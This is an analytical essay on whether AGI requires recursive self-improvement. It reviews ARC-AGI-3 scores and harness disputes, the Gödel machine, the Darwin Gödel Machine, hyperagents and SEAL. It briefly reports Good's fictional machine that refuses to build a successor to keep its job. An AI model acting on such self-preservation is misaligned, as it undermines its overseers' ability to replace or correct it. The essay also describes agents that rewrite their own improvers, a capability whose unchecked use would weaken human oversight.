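*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes three routes by which either people or AI systems could improve recursively. The genetic route changes the underlying design, which means genes in people and code or hardware in AI. The cultural route produces things that save later effort, such as textbooks, proofs and software tools. The cooperative route divides up the work, which frees resources for further specialization. For example, even with plenty of physics books, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. In recent history people have improved mostly by the cultural and cooperative routes, because genetic evolution is slow. The genetic route might matter much more for AI systems, because their code can be changed quickly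 and in detail.

The test for second-order improvement from the board-game example applies here too. An educated adult given an unfamiliar chemistry problem will learn much more slowly without her books, computer and colleagues than with them, though she will still have the arithmetic and study habits in her head. So people have improved their capacity to adapt only modestly if the "self" is an unaided brain, but enormously if it is a society. How much a language model improves its own capacity to adapt similarly depends on whether the "self" is its weights alone, the weights with a harness, or a company that includes the model.

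Self-improvement therefore seems to be the same kind of capacity in people and AI systems, since in both cases earlier effort makes later learning easier. But we have to apply the same boundary to both when deciding what counts. If libraries and universities count as human self-improvement, an AI system's stored notes and tools should count too. Requiring a machine to rewrite its own weights would set a standard that people can't meet.

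The reply also doesn't justify a strict requirement, because few individuals invented the methods that help them learn. Most people got these from teachers, who also chose what they should study and tested whether they had learned it. Liu and van der Schaar would call that extrinsic metacognition. People who lived before writing had general intelligence, even though they had done far less to improve how people learn. If they met the requirement, it was through their potential to make such improvements, which is hard to distinguish from general intelligence itself.

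### Does self-improvement follow from general ability?

If Good's argument works, it explains why general intelligence and the ability to improve oneself are hard to distinguish. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", would also be better than any person at designing machines, and so could design even better ones. Good left implicit the step that, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to design a better one. A definition of general intelligence would then not need to mention self-improvement, because any system with enough general ability would already have it.

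One weakness in Good's argument is that he compares the machine with any single person, whereas thousands of people may have helped to build it. A machine could surpass each of them at design and still fall short of what they achieved together. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, depending on how much computing power is available and how well the copies divide the work.

The argument also applies only to machines far above human level. A system that matched a well-educated adult would meet Hendrycks and co-authors' definition of AGI, but most well-educated adults couldn't design a neural network. But Good thought the gap was small and guessed, without offering a calculation, that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost.

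A system that can improve itself may not do so. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A more ordinary obstacle today is that a model may have no access to its own weights or to the computers needed to train a successor.

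Walsh objects that arguments of this kind confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve how well one does it. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and go further. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, for example, but this had not improved the method used to train them. Any improvements to that method came from human researchers, who found this hard. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a related criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, Thorstad thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems.

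Walsh's distinction is sound, but it doesn't refute Good, whose machine is excellent at design by definition. It does refute a looser argument people often make in Good's name, that a system with many impressive abilities must also be able to improve itself. A system might be superb at law, medicine and speech recognition but useless in machine-learning research. Later evidence gives Walsh's premise some support, since Liu and colleagues report that an agent's own score can diverge from how productive its descendants are. However, AI systems' growing contribution to AI research suggests that coding skill carries over to some extent.

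Self-improvement follows from general ability only if that ability includes AI research. Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must. OpenAI's definition covers most valuable work, which a system could do without being able to do AI research.

### Four imagined systems

Imagined systems can separate properties that usually occur together in people. Consider four:

- The Expert does every job that existed on the day of its release as well as the best human. It never changes after that, and can't learn a new kind of job.
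- The Learner starts out knowing little, but a month's instruction is enough for it to master any job, including ones that don't exist yet. Its thousandth job takes a month, just as its first did.
- The Packer works out how to fit parcels into vans. It edits its own code, including the part that proposes edits, and each version finds better edits than the one before. It can't do anything else.
- The Team is a few thousand copies of a language model that develop the company's next model. Each copy is about as capable and adaptable as a good graduate. They write the code and run the experiments, while twenty human managers choose the research questions and approve the results. Each new model joins the Team and makes it better at producing the next.

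The table shows how they do under four criteria. The last is self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, which means an expanding capacity to improve and doesn't require breadth.

| System | Outperforms people at most work (OpenAI) | Learns a wide range of skills efficiently (Chollet) | Has breadth and improves itself (Voss) | Improves itself, at anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Yes | No | No | No |
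| Learner | Once taught | Yes | No | No |
| Packer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Team | No | Yes | Depends on the managers | Depends on the managers |

The Packer shows that self-improvement isn't sufficient for general intelligence, because it improves itself recursively but is less general than a child who plays chess. This is a problem only for someone who treats recursion as the essence of intelligence. Voss avoids it by also requiring breadth.

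Whether the Expert should count as AGI depends on what the definition is for, as it did for the computer with unlimited resources. A government worried about unemployment should count it as AGI, but Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how it would cope with a changed world.

One of the Expert's jobs is AI research, so it could design a successor that learns, even though it can't learn anything itself. The fact that the Expert doesn't improve itself would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen next. Such a system may also be impossible. Good researchers regularly deal with problems that nobody has seen before, so a system that matched them would need some ability to adapt, if only within a single project.

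The strongest case against requiring self-improvement is the Learner, a person who could master surgery in one month and patent law in another. She would be the most adaptable person alive, and it would be very odd to say she lacked general intelligence because she wasn't getting faster at learning.

She might also have stopped getting faster because there was no room for improvement. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet ranks several ways of predicting the tosses of a possibly biased coin. The least general is to say that heads has a 73% chance every time, which works only for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

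(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The estimated chance of heads is one half before any tosses and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, so the rule works for a coin with any fixed bias. A person is more general still, because she can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction is the most general learner on the list. It is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the simpler ones, though no computer could run it in full. It always applies the same rule, so a requirement of second-order improvement would exclude it, even though its method is too good to need improving.

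The Team fails only if its managers count as outsiders, and failing it for that reason seems too harsh, because a doctoral student whose supervisor approves her experiments is still improving as a researcher. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the boundary around the whole research and development system, which can include human researchers. Yudkowsky likewise thinks it makes little practical difference whether we regard a system as one agent or a hundred, if it pursues goals coherently when seen from outside.

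But it would also be wrong to credit the models with everything the Team achieves. If the managers supply all the good ideas, the models are closer to laboratory equipment. One could test this by comparing how much progress slows when the same managers work with an earlier generation of models and when less experienced managers work with the current models. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a similar control for a single system, in which experimenters withhold the knowledge an improver has acquired and change nothing else. The difference in results shows how much that knowledge contributed.

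### Treating self-improvement as a matter of degree

The verdicts on the Learner and the Team are awkward partly because each had to be a yes or no. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, also worked for chess and Atari video games, so they were more general, though they still couldn't handle a task like going out to buy milk.

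Self-improvement also varies in degree in three respects: how much a system improves its capacity to adapt, how wide a range of problems the gain applies to, and how much of the work the system does itself. The Packer makes large gains over a tiny range without help. A student who learns how to study makes a modest gain over a wide range, with plenty of help from teachers. Calling both "self-improving" leaves out most of what we would want to know about them.

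Researchers have proposed ways to measure some of this. Liu and van der Schaar suggest measuring how efficiently an agent learns a task it hasn't seen before. One could do this before and after a period of self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses "recursive gain" for how strongly better AI research ability feeds back into later research productivity, and also considers the delay before it does. For the system's share of the work, Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which people review every change, audit the results of automatic checks, or review nothing. But that scale measures who checks the changes, and a system could propose every good idea while people did all the checking.

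One can draw a definite line on a scale, as laws and contracts often require, and different purposes call for different lines. A safety regulator might set a low threshold for how much of its own development an AI system may carry out, while a company deciding whether to replace its bookkeepers might not need a threshold for self-improvement at all.

For most purposes it seems better to define AGI by performance or adaptation and to report self-improvement separately. The Learner can then count as generally intelligent, and the Packer can count as self-improving without counting as general. Forecasters would still know how much of the improvement AI contributes, which matters most for predicting progress. A yes-or-no definition could easily group a laboratory where AI contributes a tenth of the improvement with one where it contributes nine tenths.

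## How well do current systems adapt to problems they have not seen?

A test of adaptation needs problems the system has never practised, and these are hard to find when developers train models on much of the internet. Chollet built the first ARC puzzles for this purpose in 2019, to accompany his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. The best score on the foundation's newest test rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in December. Interpreting that rise requires knowing what the test measures and what software surrounded the models.

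### Keeping stored knowledge out of the test

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its outline. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help, and the puzzles rely only on things that nearly everyone knows, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about five minutes to solve each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

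The foundation keeps the puzzles for its official scores private, but its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can prepare a model for them without seeing them. The model generates similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, most private puzzles will resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened with both tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently learned from ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the practice raised its score.

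Chollet's formula treats such practice as prior knowledge, which makes a high score less impressive. This is a reason to be cautious about recent progress on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported a winning score of 24% on the private puzzles in its 2025 competition. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Some of that gain probably came from better adaptation and some from better preparation, but the scores alone don't show how much came from each.

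### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might discover that one key moves a block, that some walls stop it, and that the level ends when the block reaches a certain corner. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the term within-task adaptivity for what these games test, because the player has to act, see what happens and reason from the new evidence.

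The foundation published only 25 of the games, as a demonstration. It holds back 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition, and many of these use mechanics that the public games lack. Its designers also check that new games differ from old ones. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

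To check that the games were fair, the foundation paid members of the public to try them, with ten first-time players per game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

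The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If a is the number the AI takes on a level and h is the human baseline, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much.

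Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15, or 15%.

The 15 is the sum of the five weights. An AI that beats people on one level earns a little extra credit, which can make up for being slow on another. But its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

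Under this formula, a system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and failed every later level would score 6.7%. The models available in March scored less than a tenth of that, so they were failing almost from the start.

### The 2026 record

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives the main results. The standard harness is the same minimal software for every model, while the provider adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer supplies.

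| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal's report of the results the foundation released on 4 December. The foundation's competition, whose entries must run offline, had a separate ARC-AGI-3 track. Tufa Labs won that track with 72.56%, but its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

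*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

### Is memory part of the system or outside help?

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on games that look easy. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest parts, including past moves.

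OpenAI changed both settings without changing the model's weights. It kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and used compaction, in which the model summarises old material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison isn't fair either, because the 38.3% comes from the public games, which the foundation describes as materially easier than the private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

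Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He told critics that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark or given knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer if they clearly report those settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

There is good evidence for treating purpose-built harnesses differently. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The designers seem to have supplied something that the first game needed and the second didn't. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and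 colleagues) describes a less trivial harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This is a sensible way to learn any game, but people chose it, not the model, and they tested it on public games.

Letting a model keep its own reasoning seems different, because doing so gives it no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline remembered why they had made their last move. Under the standard harness, a model loses its earlier reasoning except for what it writes in its notes. If it plays badly, we may learn more about its notes than about its ability to work out rules.

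The foundation believes a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which is still a reason to keep it. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and a common interface makes models from different companies easier to compare.

Whether retained memory counts as part of the adaptation depends on the definition. Wang's requires a system to revise what it knows as evidence comes in. A system that keeps losing the evidence can hardly do that, so memory belongs inside the system. Bennett would score the software, hardware and environment together, so the 62.7% and 99.9% scores belong to two different systems. On Kriuk's index, a memory setting that stays the same for every game would lower a system's score only slightly, while a harness that someone adjusts for each game would lower it a lot. If the question is how well the weights alone adapt, the adapter counts as outside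 help, but so does the standard harness, because it carries the model's notes forward.

The earlier result suggests that both the model and the harness mattered, although Constantin credits the harness rather than the model in the headline. With much the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on easier games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder private ones.

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There should have been very little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of this gain presumably came from a better record of the game. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two features separately.

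### Fast learning, at a price

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually solved a game. These results are strong evidence that Astra can learn some unfamiliar things quickly. A model relying on stored answers would not do this well on games designed to be new, and a model trying moves at random would use far too many actions.

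Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. It also tracked the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans.

However, the test counts only actions in the game, so an AI can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Chollet's formula doesn't count this computation either. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra learns from less experience than most people do, but it costs much more.

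Prior practice is harder to rule out. Once the public games were available in March, a developer could have generated thousands of similar ones and trained a model on them. The foundation's official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't easily check what a company trained on. The private games differ from the public ones, which reduces this worry because practice on one set of mechanics should help less with another. But general practice at working out unexplained games would still help with all of them. People also have some of that practice from playing video games.

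The games are also small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, so they differ a lot from a task like finding out what a company's customers want. ARC Prize cites this narrow scope and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has met the efficiency part for one family of skills.

### Did anything get better at learning?

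None of these scores measures whether a single model improves its own ability to adapt. In the standard harness, a model keeps its notes for only one game, and its score is an average over games. A model could still score 100% if it needed as many actions to understand its fifty-fifth game as its first.

In March, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on the private games, and in September Astra scored 62.7% on them with the standard harness. Comparing these scores is close to the check in the board-game example, where an earlier and a later version of a program play the same unfamiliar game. Unless special practice explains most of the difference, OpenAI's models have become much better at adapting, which is a second-order improvement if we treat the whole company as the system. The scores don't show whether OpenAI's researchers had all the ideas behind the improvement or earlier models had most of them.

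Researchers could use the same games to test a single model for second-order improvement. One copy of the model would play fifty games, keeping any notes and tools, and then play five new ones. A fresh copy would play only those five, and the researchers would count the actions each copy needed to complete them. The foundation's rule against similar games makes its collection well suited to this test, because the experienced copy should have little to reuse except better ways of learning.

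Some of Astra's behaviour suggests how it might improve. The foundation also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. These would be of little use in a game without mazes or guards. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened, and something similar could help in almost any game. If Astra kept that program for the next game, it might learn that game faster. The foundation reported that Astra built a custom set of tools for each game, but didn't report testing whether tools from one game helped with another.

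### Learning that lasts

The people who tested these games usually spent less than ten minutes on each one. A model may take much longer, but it only has to remember what it has learned until the last level. An office assistant that learns a client's habits in March still needs to know them in April, after hundreds of other jobs. The ARC tests don't measure this kind of long-term memory, so a model could get a perfect score and still forget everything by the next day.

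Over a few hours, storing new skills in notes and scripts can work well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that does all its learning this way during the test. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available after its context fills up and is reset. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on one graphics card for nine hours. Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose earlier work included the Duke harness, won first place in the competition's paper track with a related approach, which lets the model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

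The same methods may not work over weeks. As the files grow, some notes go out of date or contradict others, and the assistant has to find the right one when it needs it. Summaries lose a little detail each time the model rewrites them. Some skills are also hard to write down. An assistant can easily record a client's tax code, but an experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why. Good notes would preserve her explicit rules and perhaps some past examples, but probably not all of her judgement.

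Changing the weights could store that kind of skill, but it can make the model forget others. A network uses many of the same weights for different skills. If the new training examples are all invoices, the training program adjusts those weights to reduce errors on invoices, even if the changes make the model worse at writing contracts. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it on adding two, it quickly forgot the sums it had already learned. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by freezing most of the weights and training a small added set. Mixing in old examples takes more computing power as the number of old skills grows, and freezing weights limits how much the model can learn.

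Forgetting matters less when a new skill has to last for only one problem. In the foundation's 2024 competition, systems that trained briefly during the test reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Such a system can discard the changes from that training before its next puzzle, but an assistant that has to accumulate skills can't.

To test convincingly whether learning lasts, researchers would teach a deployed assistant a new skill, give it several weeks of other work, and then set it a new problem that needs the skill, without a reminder. They would also retest its old skills, since learning to handle invoices might make it worse at handling contracts. And they would compare it with a copy that had missed the lesson, in case the problem was easy enough to solve without it. A system could do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 and still score badly on the long-term storage that Hendrycks and co-authors include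 in their definition of AGI.

### What the foundation plans to test next

In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. By December it was developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

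To improve its own design, an AI system would need to do something closer to inventing than to looking up existing methods, since it can't look up a better learning method that doesn't exist yet. But a system could invent something for every task without getting better at inventing, so a test of recursive self-improvement would also have to compare each system before and after it changed itself.

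## How do systems that modify themselves work, and how far have they got?

A self-modifying system needs a way to produce changes and a way to decide which to keep. Language models have made producing changes much easier, because they can read a program and suggest sensible edits, but deciding which edits to keep is still hard. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude from their survey that every kind of self-improvement depends on how reliable its improvement signal is, whether that signal comes from a proof checker, a set of tests or another model.

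### Meta-learning and the Gödel machine

Meta-learning usually involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, a learner practises a single task. In the outer loop, a training program uses the learner's results on many tasks to adjust part of how it learns, such as its starting weights or the rule that updates its weights after errors. People write the outer loop. They could add a third loop to improve it, but they would have to write that one too, and the same would be true of every further loop.

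In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way out of this regress, which he named the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a single program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. It starts with a method for its ordinary work, a measure of utility that defines its goal, and axioms that describe its own code, its computer and its surroundings. While the machine works, a proof searcher looks for a proof that, for some particular rewrite,

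E[utility if it makes the rewrite now] > E[utility if it keeps searching],

where E means the expected value. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't accept a small gain that would block a large one.

In practice, nobody can supply the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. Proving that it helps would require axioms that imply how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool, and which bugs users will ask the agent to fix. Nobody has such axioms, so a faster proof searcher wouldn't solve the problem. Even with them, a proof might not exist. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that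 covers arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable, and these could include the statement that a certain rewrite would help.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of the idea was feasible until capable language-model agents existed. The systems that followed relied on tests instead of proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model with a harness written in Python, and only the harness changes. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A round goes as follows:

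1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A fixed prompt asks a language model to read the records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and to suggest one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it moves on to 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
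5. The system adds the child to the archive, unless the child no longer runs or can no longer edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a later paper with the same lead author, give a formula for a very similar rule:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n).

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. If m is 0.45, an agent with a score of 0.50 and four children gets a weight of about 0.12. An agent with a score of 0.40 and no children gets about 0.38, so the system is three times as likely to pick it. The system can therefore keep building on weaker agents, which matters because some changes become useful only after later changes build on them. In one experiment, two of the best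 agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes, such as letting later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

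Some of the gains carried over to other models and benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the SWE-bench run. When they put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the evolved harness, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

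Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether self-modification itself mattered by running a version in which the first agent made every edit. The agents in this version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at editing agents than the first one was, which is some evidence of second-order improvement. The evidence is weaker than the check in the board-game example would provide, because the self-modifying run and this one soon had different agents to edit.

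*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a variation on this design, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its harness, mainly by adding tools, while working on a problem instead of between rounds.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmarks and its self-modification both requiring the same skill, coding. An agent that gets better at the benchmarks will therefore probably get better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this wouldn't hold for an agent that writes poetry, because its poems could improve without it getting any better at editing Python.

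Even within coding, an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. The search method in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore ranks an agent by its descendants' estimated scores, and it outperformed earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot in less time.

Hyperagents drop the assumption that doing the task and modifying the system require the same skill. A hyperagent is a single codebase containing a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The improver starts with almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. This design also removes the fixed prompt in step 2 above, which people had written specifically for diagnosing coding agents.

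Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report medians. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran them for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, and the robotics score from 0.060 to 0.372.

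The robotics test was demanding because the agents had practised writing rewards for walking and now had to write one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The obvious reward makes the robot stand still at full height, but the hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump, which lifts its body higher.

The rise from 0% overstates the improvement, because the first agent gave its answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read and so scored zero regardless of the underlying model's judgement. A better comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers customised by hand for the new tasks. It reached 59% and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore did at least roughly as well without customisation as the older design did with it.

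### Moving an improver to a new field

The most important experiment took hyperagents from those runs and gave them an unfamiliar job: producing an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured the result with

imp@k = best test score among k new agents − score of the starting agent,

where validation scores decide which new agent counts as the best. They set k to 50 and stopped the improver from editing itself during the test. They also moved the two parts of the hyperagent separately.

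| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This closely resembles the check in the board-game example. Two improvers start from the same task agent and get the same number of attempts, and the evolved one does far better. An improver from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the earlier tasks gained nothing in the new field.

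The result has weaknesses. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so much of the 0.620 could come from knowing how to fix the format. An evolved improver could also call the language model more often during each attempt, so the two sides may have used different amounts of compute. The estimates are also rough because there were only five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for moving the task agent alone runs from 0 to 0.56.

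The advantage also shrank over a longer run. When the researchers let all the parts evolve for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The experience seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final score. In another run, the task agent began as a strong human-written grader, so there was no format error to fix. The system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

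Much of what the improvers had learned was how to keep records of scores and of why changes had failed. In one run, an improver noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but rejected too many. It also noted that a later change had over-corrected, so generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver then aimed for something in between. Notes like these would help with almost any task, which makes the transfer to mathematics more believable.

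In a side experiment, the researchers let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The hyperagents started from random choice and, in every run, reinvented versions of a standard formula for balancing proven options against untried ones. The average score with these rules was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but with so few runs these differences could be due to chance.

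### Models that write their own training data

All the systems above leave the model's weights unchanged. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and co-authors at MIT published in 2025, has a model write the text used to update its own weights. Given a new passage, the model writes notes on it, usually a list of things that follow from the text. A training program updates the weights on these notes, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write notes like those that led to correct answers. The model is learning to write notes it can learn from more effectively, which is a modest form of second-order improvement.

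In one test, a model that trained directly on each passage answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. With SEAL's notes it answered 47.0%, slightly more than with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But when SEAL trained on passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

Some 2026 systems revise whole training sets, and their gains tend to fade. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covers 114 studies of self-improving systems, including one of ECG-RSI, which revises the training data for a model that reads heart recordings. Over three rounds, the model's error rate on the examples that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. But on seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, performed best after two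 rounds, and a third round cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

ECG-RSI also provides some evidence about its improver. The system did better when its methods for producing data kept changing than when the researchers froze them after the first round. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, the two versions soon had different models to work on.

### Searching for better algorithms

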